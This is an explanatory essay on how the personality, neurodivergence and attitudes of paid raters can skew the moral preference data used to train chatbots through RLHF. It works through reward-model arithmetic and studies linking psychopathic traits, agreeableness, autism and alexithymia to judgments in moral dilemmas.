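# How the trait makeup of annotator pools shapes moral preference data

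## How raters' judgments become a reward signal

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. Developers then adjust the model so that people find its answers helpful and acceptable. They rely for much of this on raters, who are usually paid to judge which of several answers is better, safer or more ethical. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters differ from one another in personality, neurology, politics and upbringing, and those who sign up for the work are not a random sample of the public. Several steps determine whether any of this affects the finished model.

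A user asks a model what to do about her father, who is dying and of sound mind and wants her help arranging an assisted death, which is legal where they live. In answer A, the model advises her to respect his wish because the life is his, and offers to help her prepare. In answer B, it advises her to decline because taking part in ending a life is wrong even at the person's own request, and discusses pain relief and hospice care instead. The exchange is fictional, but the dilemma is a standard one. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) cites the same choice from MoralChoice, a collection that includes 680 scenarios in which both options break some rule of common morality. Neither answer contains a factual mistake, and some decent people will pick A while others pick B.

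People also want incompatible things from an answer. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four answers to each contested prompt and to rate criteria for a good answer. One prompt came from a fictional manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criteria participants endorsed included both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. Preference data are therefore not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematics problems are, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

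### From comparisons to a score

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the pipeline into four steps: raters rank answers, and developers then combine the rankings, fit a reward model, and train the language model against it.

Raters compare two answers, A and B, and the interface limits what they can record. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties, while the public comparison site LMArena does allow them. Almost every developer then reduces the record to a chosen answer and a rejected one, so a rater who slightly prefers A leaves the same record as one who finds B abhorrent. Where several raters have judged the same pair, developers may take a majority vote or keep the share who chose each answer.

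The reward model comes next. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add a component that gives a single number for each question and answer. Call the two numbers r_A and r_B. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects them to the raters' choices:

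P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give answer A a 50% probability of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to both doesn't change the probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes fitting the model as adjusting it until its win probabilities match the human win rates in the data. If 60% of the choices favour A, the best-fitting lead is about 0.41. If 48% do, the lead is about −0.08, which means B has the higher score.

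Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for diverging too far from the starting model. Some skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons (direct preference optimization is the best-known method), but the comparisons still come from the same raters.

The formula assumes that all raters share one score, r, for each answer, and it treats disagreement as random error around that score. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) identifies this as the assumption of the classical formulations. If 48 of 100 raters choose A, the formula describes a hundred interchangeable people who would each choose A 48% of the time. The fitted scores would be the same if 48 of the raters would always choose A and the other 52 never would. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise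 choices alone cannot reveal the underlying mix of rater types, and that developers would need rankings of three or more answers to recover it.

From pooled comparisons, a reward model can learn only an average over raters, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calls the "pooled win probability". Lambert lists the annotator's psychology and culture among the things compressed into that one number. The average may therefore change depending on which raters are included.

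### Kinds of trait and how researchers measure them

The cases in later sections involve four kinds of rater characteristic, and the evidence for each is only as good as its measurement.

Psychological traits are lasting tendencies in how a person feels, thinks and acts. The most common scheme, the Big Five, describes personality in terms of openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers measure these traits with questionnaires in which people rate how well statements such as "I am considerate of others" describe them. A person's total for each trait falls on a continuous scale with no natural cut-off. Ten-item versions fit easily into a rating job but give noisier scores than the long forms, which have hundreds of items.

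Neurodivergence covers conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia. A clinician decides whether someone is autistic from interviews, observation and developmental history. A questionnaire on autistic traits instead gives everyone a score, including the large majority who would never qualify for a diagnosis. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because social anxiety can raise a non-autistic person's score and many autistic adults have never seen a diagnostician. Online studies often ask people whether they have a diagnosis and don't verify the answer.

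Attitudes include political outlook, religious belief and views on free speech, which researchers measure by asking people about them in surveys. Moral foundations are closely related to attitudes. According to moral foundations theory, moral judgment rests on a handful of basic concerns, and *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) lists six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. Researchers use questionnaires to measure how much each concern matters to a person. In the fictional example, raters who put liberty first might lean towards answer A and those who put purity first towards answer B, but this is only a guess.

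Demographic groups (age, gender, education, ethnicity, country) describe a person's place in society. When two groups' ratings differ, the cause could be attitudes, experience or something else that goes with membership, and the gap alone does not show which. Demographics, like traits, are usually self-reported, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, cite evidence that some crowdworkers give false demographic answers to protect their privacy. Demographics are much easier than traits to compare with the wider population, because a census records how many adults are over 65 or hold a degree but not how agreeable they are. To show that a pool is unusually agreeable, researchers need answers to the same questionnaire from a representative sample of the population.

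### When the makeup of a pool matters

A skewed pool produces a skewed model only if all of the following hold:

1. The pool differs from the target population in how common or how strong the trait is.
2. The trait moves the judgment.
3. The difference survives aggregation and training.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter explain that a trait skews labels only when it affects both who joins the annotator pool and how they judge. In their example, a cyclist who resents cars parked in bike lanes may be more willing to label photographs of possible violations, and also quicker to see a violation where others see none. The labels would still be right if cyclists were more likely to sign up but judged the photographs like everyone else, or if they judged more harshly but were no more likely than others to sign up.

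Whether a pool differs from the target population depends on which population that is, and developers do not always have the public in mind. Coyne notes that the OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and that they screened applicants for agreement with their own labels. Coyne considers worries about representation misplaced if raters serve only to extend the designers' judgment to new cases. The worries apply where raters stand in for a community's views, or where their verdicts carry authority because they represent the public. I think most of the interest in rater traits comes from these two uses, since companies present their models as serving people at large.

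OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) shows how hard it is to match such a population. It gathered rankings from over 1,000 people worldwide to compare public views with the company's rules for model behaviour. OpenAI concedes that requiring participants to read English, among other criteria, introduced selection bias.

Whether a difference survives training is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Majority voting can erase a minority's influence on a question or make a narrow majority look unanimous. Instructions to raters can override their own leanings, and later training can obscure what the model learned from the comparisons. Lambert writes that the link from data to behaviour remains largely unaudited because industrial RLHF is closed.

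### The arithmetic of a skewed pool

Return to the dying father, and imagine a trait that 10% of the population has. Of the people with the trait, 60% prefer answer A. Of everyone else, 48% do. Support for A in the population is

0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 48% = 49.2%,

so B wins narrowly. Now let people with the trait supply 30% of the judgments in the rater pool. (Judgments are the right thing to count, because a rater who labels a thousand pairs weighs as much as a thousand raters who label one.) Support for A in the pool is

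0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 48% = 51.6%,

and the majority flips. Nobody has changed their mind, and no rater has made an error.

The shift is the gap in opinion times the gap in share, or 12 points × 0.20 = 2.4 points, so it is small unless both gaps are large. An opinion gap of 5 points and a share gap of 10 points move the average by half a point, while gaps of 30 and 40 points move it by 12. The same reasoning applies to a trait that comes in degrees, such as agreeableness. If support for A rises by 4 points per standard deviation of the trait, and the pool averages half a standard deviation above the population, the shift is 4 × 0.5 = 2 points.

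A shift of 2.4 points towards A changes the verdict only where A's true support lies between 47.6% and 50%. If 70% of the population had preferred A, the pool would have reported 72.4%, and A would still have won. A simulation by Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, fits this pattern. They simulated a population split equally between people who were lenient and people who were strict about which tweets were offensive, then trained classifiers on pools in which the lenient group was over-represented. As the gap in opinion between the groups grew, the classifiers' probabilities drifted further from the share of people who had flagged each tweet. But their accuracy on the yes-or-no label hardly differed from that of classifiers trained on a balanced pool.

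However, the makeup of the rater pool may affect close questions more than the multiplication suggests. The same researchers expect rater characteristics to matter most on ambiguous items, where people fall back on personal habits of judgment. If so, the opinion gap between raters with different traits is widest on the questions whose verdicts are easiest to flip.

The calculation also assumes that raters with the trait resemble people with the trait who never sign up. Post-stratification, a survey method that reweights a sample to match the population, depends on the same assumption.

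### Why a weak trait can still shift an average

Studies of rater traits often report variance explained (R²), the share of the variance in ratings that a set of variables accounts for. The figures tend to look negligible, but a trait with a low R² can still matter. In the example above, the trait flipped the majority even though it explained only about 1.2% of the variance among the votes in the pool.[^1]

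[^1]: For yes-or-no votes, R² is the variance between the groups divided by the total variance: (0.30 × 0.70 × 0.12²) / (0.516 × 0.484) ≈ 0.012.

R² measures how well the trait predicts one person's vote, while the skew measures how far the pool's trait makeup shifts the overall share for A. A single vote also depends on many other things, such as a bereavement, a religious upbringing, the wording of the answer, or fatigue. Those influences push some raters towards A and others towards B, so they largely cancel as the number of raters grows. The typical random error in the share for A is about 5 points with 100 raters and about half a point with 10,000, but the skew is 2.4 points in both cases. With more than roughly 430 raters, the skew exceeds the typical random error. Recruiting more people from the same skewed source reduces the random error but not the skew, so the wrong figure only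 looks more precise.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A 2020 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias*, explains Meng's example of an election poll of 2.3 million people in which Trump voters are just 0.001 less likely to answer. Meng finds such a sample worth about as much as a simple random sample of 400. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found the same problem in vaccination surveys in India in 2021. Compared with official records, a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37% on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 was off by 14%.

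Few preference datasets have hundreds of raters on any one question. With 17 raters, the typical random error is about 12 points, five times the skew, so nobody could detect the trait's influence from the dying father's case alone. But a reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons. If the trait pushes raters the same way on every question about assisted dying, the random errors cancel across those questions and the trait's effect remains. Most of that effect will cancel too if the trait pushes raters towards permissive answers on some questions and strict answers on others, with no pattern detectable from the text.

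## Psychopathic and Big Five traits in sacrificial dilemmas

Much of the evidence that personality affects moral judgment comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway train car is about to kill five railway workers. You are on a walkway above the track beside a large stranger. If you push him off, his body will stop the car, but he will die. Psychologists call pushing him the utilitarian response because it saves the most lives. They call refusing to push him the deontological response because it obeys the rule against killing. Most people refuse. *The mismeasure of morals* (Bartels and Pizarro, 2011) cites research in which up to 90% did.

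Bartels and Pizarro wanted to know what the other 10% were like. They gave 208 undergraduates 14 dilemmas of this type and a 30-item questionnaire on psychopathic traits, such as callousness, low empathy and thrill-seeking. These traits vary across the general population, and a high score isn't a diagnosis. Students with higher scores tended to favour the utilitarian responses more (r = 0.38, where correlations run from −1 to 1 and 0 means no linear relationship). The link was almost as strong after adjustment for gender and the wish to make a good impression. Machiavellianism, a tendency to be cynical and manipulative, had a similar correlation of 0.35.

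The correlation of 0.38 applies to a student's average over all 14 dilemmas. Correlations for single dilemmas were lower, ranging from 0.06 to 0.37 with a mean of about 0.23, because one answer contains more random noise than an average of 14. A rater's verdict on one pair of chatbot answers is also a single noisy judgment.

Later studies mostly found a weaker link. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 27 samples with 4,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathic traits and atypical moral judgment. For sacrificial dilemmas alone it was 0.16, less than half of what Bartels and Pizarro had found. Results varied widely, from −0.33 in one dilemma sample to 0.38 in two others, partly because the studies used different questionnaires. Four samples that used versions of Bartels and Pizarro's scale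 averaged 0.30, while eight that used the Levenson scale averaged 0.06.

Even a correlation of 0.16 may be too high. Across all the moral tasks in the meta-analysis, published samples averaged 0.18 and unpublished ones 0.03, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.12 among 869 Chinese students, which is a reasonable example of what to expect.

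### Why one answer is ambiguous

A participant who says she would push the stranger may want to save as many lives as possible. She may instead not mind killing him very much, in which case she need not have cared much about the five workers. Or she may prefer acting to standing by, whatever is at stake. The dilemma offers only two options, and pushing fits all three explanations.

In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) trace the ambiguity to two confounds. In the standard dilemma, choosing the better outcome always means breaking the rule against killing, so strong concern for outcomes looks the same as weak concern for the rule. The better outcome also always requires action, while obeying the rule always means doing nothing.

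They illustrate the confound with action by reversing the footbridge dilemma. The man is already falling into the path of the trolley, where his body would stop it, and you could save him by grabbing his arm, so doing nothing saves the five. Two people who both refused to push him in the original dilemma would now choose differently if their reasons differed. Someone who refused because they believe life must be protected would grab his arm, while someone who refused because they dislike intervening would let him fall.

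Because of this ambiguity, the finding on psychopathic traits could mean that callous people care less about causing harm or, taken at face value, that they care more about the general good. Gawronski and Ng think the first explanation is more likely and the second unlikely, given what else psychologists know about psychopathy.

### The CNI model

Gawronski and his collaborators developed the CNI model to separate these explanations. It measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction over action (I). Participants answer four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, you direct a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student with an immune deficiency has caught a contagious virus.

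| Version | Proposed action | Effect of the virus on others | Someone guided by consequences would | Someone guided by norms would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give her a drug that stops the virus spreading but will kill her | Kills children and seniors | Act | Not act |
| 2 | Give her the same drug | Causes stomach cramps | Not act | Not act |
| 3 | Take her out of quarantine for treatment at home, without which she will die | Causes stomach cramps | Act | Act |
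| 4 | Take her out of quarantine for the same treatment | Kills children and seniors | Not act | Act |

Someone with a pure preference for inaction would refuse to act in all four versions. The footbridge dilemma has the structure of version 1, so a person's answer to it doesn't show what they would do in the other three.

The model treats each answer as the end of a branching path, or processing tree:

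1. With probability C, the answer follows the consequences.
2. If it doesn't, then with probability N it follows the norm.
3. If it follows neither, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I.

Adding up the branches that end in action gives the probability of acting in each version:

Version 1: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Version 2: (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Version 3: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

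Version 4: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Subtracting the probability of acting in version 2 from that in version 1 leaves C, the extra willingness to act when action does more good than harm. Subtracting the version 2 probability from that in version 4 leaves (1 − C)N, which gives N once C is known. Researchers fit all four equations at once, choosing the values of C, N and I that best reproduce the observed answers. An I above 0.5 indicates a lean towards inaction.

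Data from Li and colleagues show what the extra versions add. They compared the 174 students who scored highest on psychopathic traits with the 188 who scored lowest. Each student answered six dilemmas in all four versions. The average shares of answers in favour of acting were:

| Version | Low psychopathic traits | High psychopathic traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1: kill one to prevent deaths | 41% | 50% |
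| 2: kill one to prevent a minor harm | 26% | 36% |
| 3: save one at the risk of a minor harm | 75% | 65% |
| 4: save one at the risk of deaths | 60% | 54% |

(The labels describe the virus example, and the other five dilemmas have the same structure.) The high group looks more utilitarian on version 1 alone, but its members were also more willing to kill when the benefit was trivial and less willing to save someone when the risk was trivial. Neither choice serves the general good. The gap between versions 1 and 2 is similar in the two groups (15 and 14 points), so they were about equally sensitive to consequences. Sensitivity to norms is about 0.4 in the low group and 0.2 in the high group. Li and colleagues' analysis likewise found a significant difference in N but not in C or I.

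One objection to the model, which Gawronski and Ng discuss, is that participants often disagree with the researchers about which actions do more good than harm or which ones a norm forbids. Gawronski and Ng reply that C, N and I describe patterns in the answers, not what people were thinking. The reply is fair, but it means that a low C need not indicate indifference to the general good, since a participant may just doubt that the drug would stop the virus.

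### What replicates for psychopathic traits

Gawronski and Ng pooled the CNI studies and found that people with stronger psychopathic traits were much less sensitive to norms (r = −0.45). They were also slightly less sensitive to consequences (r = −0.15) and had a slightly weaker preference for inaction (r = −0.16).

The result for norms is very robust across samples. The result for consequences did not replicate among the Chinese students, American workers on Prolific (a website where researchers recruit paid participants), several samples of British Prolific workers, or Polish participants recruited online. The link with inaction was also absent in several samples. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that people high in psychopathic traits care less about the general good, but it gives little reason to think they care more.

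*Effects of Primary and Secondary Psychopathy on Deontological and Utilitarian Response Tendencies* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a conflicting result from 1,170 young people in China, tested with an older method that has counterparts only to versions 1 and 2. Callous and manipulative traits were associated with a weaker tendency to reject harm but were unrelated to concern for outcomes. Impulsive and antisocial traits were also associated with a weaker tendency to reject harm, partly through alexithymia (difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions), but with slightly more concern for outcomes. In *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a CNI study of 443 American Prolific workers, callous and manipulative traits mattered more for sensitivity to norms than impulsive and antisocial ones did. A single psychopathy score may therefore combine traits that affect judgments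 differently.

Of the 14 studies of psychopathic traits that Gawronski and Ng list, 12 recruited participants through Prolific or Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Researchers hire raters for preference data through the same sites, so the link between these traits and judgments in sacrificial dilemmas holds among the kind of people who become raters. A correlation within the samples cannot show whether such people have more of these traits than the public does.

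Scores for C and N were also stable when American MTurk workers took the test twice, a month apart, with correlations of 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. The correlation for I was only 0.41, which may be one reason its links with personality are less consistent.

### Judging an act and choosing it

Raters evaluate answers rather than decide what they would do themselves. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students whether the sacrifice in each dilemma was acceptable and whether they would make it. Students with stronger psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would make the sacrifice, but no more likely to call it acceptable. Hauser, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, describe the possible explanation that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong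 but lack the motivation to act on it. If so, psychopathic traits would affect preference data less than the dilemma studies suggest.

However, the evidence for this distinction is weak. The result for choices was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the fact that one result is significant and the other is not does not establish that the two differ. Gawronski and Ng report contrary evidence from the CNI studies, where psychopathic traits were linked to low sensitivity to norms for both kinds of question among MTurk and Prolific workers.

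Telling raters to set their own views aside may not help either. In another study that Gawronski and Ng review, some MTurk workers said whether they personally found each action acceptable, and others said whether society would. Sensitivity to norms varied with psychopathic traits both in workers' own standards and in their perception of society's. Raters trying to apply the public's standards could therefore still disagree about what those standards are.

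### Agreeableness, openness and honesty-humility

There are fewer studies of everyday personality traits. Gawronski and Ng describe three on the Big Five. Among 195 MTurk workers, more agreeable people were more sensitive to norms, and more extraverted people were more sensitive to consequences. People high in openness scored higher on all three parameters. A preregistered study of another 240 MTurk workers found the same pattern. But in a preregistered study of 250 American students, only the link between agreeableness and sensitivity to norms replicated.

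Gawronski and Ng attribute the failure to less reliable CNI scores among the students and less variation in several measures. They may be right, but agreeableness is still the only Big Five trait whose link appeared in all three samples.

Other research uses the HEXACO scheme, which has six traits, including honesty-humility (sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed). In two German studies with 142 and 249 participants, people higher in honesty-humility were more sensitive to norms. Emotionality went with greater sensitivity to consequences and a stronger preference for inaction, and conscientiousness predicted none of these three measures. The German studies tested only six of the 18 combinations of trait and measure. The link between honesty-humility and norms reappeared in two preregistered studies of 273 and 270 American Prolific workers.

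Across these Big Five and HEXACO studies, the significant correlations ranged in size from 0.18 to 0.46, larger than the 0.12 to 0.13 for political outlook. But this range omits the student sample in which most of the links did not appear, so it probably overstates the strength of the links.

Research using a different method partly supports this. *Personality and moral judgment*, by Smillie, Katic and Laham, reports two studies with 843 participants in total. The studies linked a preference for judging acts by their outcomes to intellect, the curious and intellectually engaged side of openness. Smillie adds in the magazine Psyche that more agreeable participants leaned towards deontological judgments. The 20 dilemmas also covered animal experiments and keeping secrets, so these traits may influence judgments beyond questions about killing.

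In some studies, participants judged other people's conduct, which is closer to a rater's task. In the preregistered study *The association between personality traits and third-party moral judgment*, 405 people read short stories in which one person harmed or didn't harm another, intentionally or not. Participants higher in honesty-humility judged the conduct more harshly overall. The Psyche article describes an experiment in which participants watched one person split money with another. More agreeable participants rated generous offers as more moral, whatever the recipient had done earlier. Participants high in openness gave more weight to how generous the recipient had been in a previous round.

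### From a correlation to a shift in the pool

If the relationship is roughly linear, a correlation can replace the points per standard deviation in the earlier calculation, and the shift then comes out in standard deviations. Take the correlation of 0.12 from the Chinese students, and suppose that a rater pool averages half a standard deviation above the population in psychopathic traits. The mean judgment then moves by

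0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 standard deviations

towards the utilitarian response. The meta-analytic correlation of 0.16 would give 0.08, and Bartels and Pizarro's 0.38 would give 0.19. The half standard deviation is only an illustration.

In the Chinese data on version 1, the high group favoured acting 9 percentage points more often than the low group. The groups were about 2.8 standard deviations apart on the trait, so each standard deviation corresponded to roughly 3 points. A pool half a standard deviation above the population would therefore favour the sacrifice about 1.6 points more often, which would change the majority answer only if the split was very close.

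On version 3, where the action saves a life, the same pool would favour acting about 1.8 points *less* often. The two shifts would nearly cancel in a count of how often raters favour action. They would not cancel in a reward model, which could learn both because the text of each dilemma makes clear whether the action kills or saves someone. Its scores would then give slightly less weight to the life of the person directly affected.

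Weighting the pool to match the population's gender balance, which is easy to measure, would leave most of the skew from psychopathic traits in place. In Bartels and Pizarro's sample, men scored higher than women on these traits and gave more utilitarian responses. But the traits still predicted those responses after adjustment for gender and social desirability, with a standardized coefficient of 0.34, close to the original correlation of 0.38.

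### From runaway trolleys to chatbot answers

Participants in these studies did not judge a chatbot's answers, so the results don't show whether the same traits would affect preference data. The nearest evidence concerns whether the patterns extend to other moral behaviour, and it is mixed. Gawronski and Ng report that answers to traditional dilemmas predict real conduct inconsistently. They also describe two studies in which Prolific workers predicted 70 coin flips and reported how often they had been right. Workers could lie to win money for themselves in one study and for charity in the other. Those less sensitive to norms reported more suspiciously high scores in both. Workers more sensitive to consequences were no more likely to cheat for charity.

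Psychopathic traits also seem to influence moral judgment beyond sacrificial dilemmas. In responses to moral foundations questionnaires, Marshall and colleagues found that people with stronger psychopathic traits gave less weight to preventing harm (r = −0.26) and to fairness (r = −0.17). Both concerns come up far more often than sacrificial dilemmas in ordinary requests to chatbots.

Details of a dilemma can change people's answers even when the number of lives at stake stays the same. *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014) revised 46 dilemmas and confirmed that judgments depend on whether the person acting causes the harm directly, who benefits, whether the victim would have died anyway, and whether the harm is intended. It also cites evidence that people lean towards inaction when a dilemma uses the word "kill" and towards action when it uses "save". Two chatbot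 answers can differ in all these ways, and in accuracy, length and tone, so a rater may prefer one for non-moral reasons. That would weaken the influence of moral traits on the rater's choice.

A trait's influence is most likely to carry over when a prompt closely resembles one of the dilemmas. The CNI set includes a dilemma about assisted suicide, which resembles the case of the dying father. If low sensitivity to norms carries over, raters with strong psychopathic traits should choose answer A, which offers to help arrange the death, more often than other raters. But a rater who cares deeply about the father's wishes would also choose A. Preference data would not distinguish these two motives, just as a choice to sacrifice one person in the footbridge dilemma does not distinguish concern for five lives from indifference to one.

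## Autism and alexithymia in moral judgment

Autistic and non-autistic people give similar answers to most moral questions researchers have asked them. Autism may make little difference to moral judgment, or it may come with several differences that cancel out when averaged. Researchers have tried to tell these possibilities apart in much of their work since 2015, and a good deal of that work concerns alexithymia, or trouble recognizing and describing one's own emotions.

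Autism and alexithymia often occur together, but many people have one without the other. The review *Alexithymia in neurodevelopmental populations* (2026) reports that 33–63% of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about 10% of the general population. Alexithymia is therefore a possible confounder when autistic people judge something differently, because the difference may come from alexithymia rather than autism itself. Some researchers attribute the empathy difficulties often seen in autism mainly to alexithymia. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence for this hypothesis as mixed.

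### Two traits with opposite effects

An early study found autistic adults more willing than others to sacrifice one person in a footbridge-type dilemma, but it used only one dilemma of each type. Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016), in *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, gave 18 scenarios to 15 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults. Six involved harming someone by physical force, six involved harming someone less directly, such as by diverting a trolley, and six were practical questions with no moral content. The autistic participants reported stronger emotion in all three kinds of scenario, but their choices did not differ significantly from the other group's.

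That result is weak evidence that the groups are alike. In the physical-force dilemmas, autistic participants accepted the sacrifice 12 percentage points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 points less to 4 points more. A study of 31 people could easily miss a difference that would matter in a dataset.

Patil and colleagues then looked within the autistic group, where seven of the 15 had clinical levels of alexithymia. People with more autistic traits were less willing to make the sacrifice (standardized coefficient −0.70) and people with more alexithymia were more willing (0.84), each with the other trait held constant. Patil and colleagues attribute the first effect to personal distress, arguing that demanding social situations upset people with strong autistic traits, which makes them reluctant to do harm themselves. They attribute the second to weaker concern for the victim.

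The effects of autism and alexithymia can cancel out when groups are compared by their averages. Suppose that being autistic lowers support for a sacrifice by 8 points and that alexithymia raises it by 20 points in anyone. If half of autistic people and 10% of everyone else have alexithymia, the net effect is a 2-point increase in both groups, so their averages don't differ.

| Group | Support without alexithymia | Support with alexithymia | Share with alexithymia | Average support |
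|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 32% | 52% | 50% | 42% |
| Not autistic | 40% | 60% | 10% | 42% |

The two groups have the same average, although autistic people are 8 points less supportive than non-autistic people in both columns. Autistic people's higher rate of alexithymia exactly offsets this difference: −8 + (0.50 − 0.10) × 20 = 0.

The same thing can happen with traits that come in degrees. If the two traits have a correlation of r with each other, then

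correlation of autistic traits with the judgment = β(autistic traits) + r × β(alexithymia),

where each β is the standardized coefficient with the other trait held constant. With Patil and colleagues' coefficients and an r of 0.5, the correlation would be −0.70 + 0.5 × 0.84 = −0.28, much weaker than the coefficient suggests. With an r of about 0.83, it would be zero. Statisticians call this suppression, because each trait hides part of the other's effect until an analysis includes both.

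Chance can produce the same pattern. When two traits are positively correlated, their effects are hard to separate in a regression, and if one coefficient is overestimated, the other is usually underestimated. Noise in small samples therefore often produces large coefficients with opposite signs. Patil and colleagues' regression had five predictors (the two traits, age, gender and depression) for 15 people. However, they had predicted both directions from earlier research, and the study of 1,170 young people in China described earlier also lends some support to the alexithymia effect. A much larger sample is needed to estimate the size of the autistic-trait effect reliably.

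### Equal averages without the same reasoning

Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, dealt with the confounder by matching. They compared 25 autistic adults with 22 non-autistic adults who had similar levels of alexithymia, after removing two non-autistic participants to match the groups more closely. Participants read 100 statements, such as "I bought you a present" and "I broke your phone on purpose", and rated how acceptable it would be to say each one to another person. They later picked the emotion that each statement made them feel.

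Autistic and non-autistic participants' average ratings did not differ significantly. But among non-autistic participants, alexithymia was strongly related to the ratings (r = 0.72). Those with more alexithymia thought it more acceptable to say things that cause fear, anger, sadness or disgust, and less acceptable to say things that make people happy. Among autistic participants, the correlation was −0.05. Non-autistic participants who identified unusual emotions also gave unusual moral ratings (r = 0.74), while autistic participants showed almost no such link (r = 0.09).

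Brewer and colleagues infer that the non-autistic participants consulted their feelings and the autistic participants used something else, perhaps learned social norms. The groups are small, but chance would not easily explain the difference between the two alexithymia correlations (p = 0.002). Alexithymia scores varied less in the autistic group, which would weaken any correlation. But if alexithymia had affected both groups' ratings equally, the narrower range would have reduced the autistic group's correlation only to about 0.55.

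This finding conflicts with Patil and colleagues' result, in which alexithymia did predict autistic people's judgments. The conflict may come from the tasks. Patil's participants decided whether they would push a man to his death, which is more upsetting than evaluating whether a remark is acceptable, as Brewer's participants did. Raters of chatbot answers are closer to Brewer's participants, both because their task is less upsetting and because they evaluate rather than choose an action. But with samples this small, one of the two findings may be wrong.

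Brewer and colleagues matched their groups on alexithymia to test whether autism matters apart from it, so they needed a non-autistic group with unusually high alexithymia. Researchers who want to know how a surplus of autistic raters would affect a dataset should instead compare ordinary autistic and non-autistic people, without matching them on alexithymia.

### Care, fairness and loyalty

Larger studies have used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, compared 307 people who reported a formal autism diagnosis with 415 non-autistic people. They analysed women and men separately.

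| Foundation | Autistic women compared with other women | Autistic men compared with other men |
|---|---|---|
| Care | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Fairness | Higher | No significant difference (p = 0.08) |
| Loyalty | Lower | No significant difference |
| Authority | Lower | No significant difference |
| Sanctity | No significant difference | No significant difference |

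Each of the three differences among women accounts for only about 2–3% of the variance in scores. The result for Care matters because the public sometimes confuses autism with callousness. As described in the previous section, people with stronger psychopathic traits give less weight to preventing harm, but Greenberg and colleagues point out that their autistic participants did not.

The abstract sounds stronger than these results. It reports lower scores on Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity for "autistic people or those with a systemizing cognitive profile", meaning people drawn more to analysing rule-based systems than to empathizing. It does not mention that the significant differences between autistic and non-autistic people appeared only among women, or that the two groups did not differ significantly on Sanctity in either sex. The abstract also says that autistic people put Fairness above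 Care, but non-autistic men did too. The article's conclusion is more cautious and describes most of the differences as small.

The results also don't establish that autism affects moral values only in women. The study had fewer men than women, including only 116 non-autistic men, so it was less likely to detect a difference of the same size among men. A direct test would compare the gap between autistic and non-autistic women with the same gap among men.

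Greenberg and colleagues also found signs of different reasoning behind similar scores. Among 85 autistic participants, those with a stronger interest in systems gave more weight to Fairness (r = 0.24), while the correlation was −0.04 among 173 non-autistic participants. The correlation was again close to zero in a second sample of 7,595 visitors to a website about morality. That sample provides little direct evidence about autism, because the website did not ask about diagnoses. It also offers little support for the abstract's claim about systemizing people, since their scores for Loyalty and Authority were nearly the same as everyone else's.

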